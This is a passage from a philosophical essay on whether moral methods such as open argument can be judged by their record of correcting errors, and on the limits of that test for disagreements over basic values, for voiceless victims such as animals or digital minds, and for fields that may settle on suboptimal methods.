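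The best reply to the regress is that people can judge methods by whether they correct errors. Suppose that, over 100 years, village elders correctly predict whether the river will flood 60 times, and predictions based on written records are correct 80 times. The villagers don't want to drown, so by their own standards they have a reason to trust the records. Many moral opinions also rest on factual claims. If a slaveholder said that the people he enslaved could not learn to read, anyone could test the claim by teaching them. Open argument has the further advantage that people can use it to criticise itself, for instance by showing that debates reward eloquence more than truth. People are less likely to discover the faults of a method that forbids questions.

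This gives people a reason to prefer some methods regardless of which ones they grew up with. That reason no longer helps when people still disagree after agreeing on the facts and removing the contradictions in their views. Suppose one society puts family partiality at five and another at ten. A method that moves people from ten to five corrects an error by the first society's standard and creates one by the second's. An event such as a flood can't show which standard is right. A good record on factual questions is some evidence that a method encourages careful thought, but it doesn't show that the method finds the right basic values.

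Someone must also notice an error before anyone can correct it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that past moral progress depended heavily on mistreated groups protesting and organising. Chickens can't do this, and people might design digital minds that never complain. Open argument could go on for centuries without correcting such mistreatment, because the victims would take no part in it.

Even science, which can test its ideas against nature, may stop improving. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that AI could make existing theories and techniques so productive that scientists would have little reason to seek better ones. Moral debate has fewer outside checks, so it could more easily settle into a method that looks better than every nearby alternative but is worse than one nobody has tried. This is a reason to let some communities keep reflecting in ways that seem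 mistaken to others.
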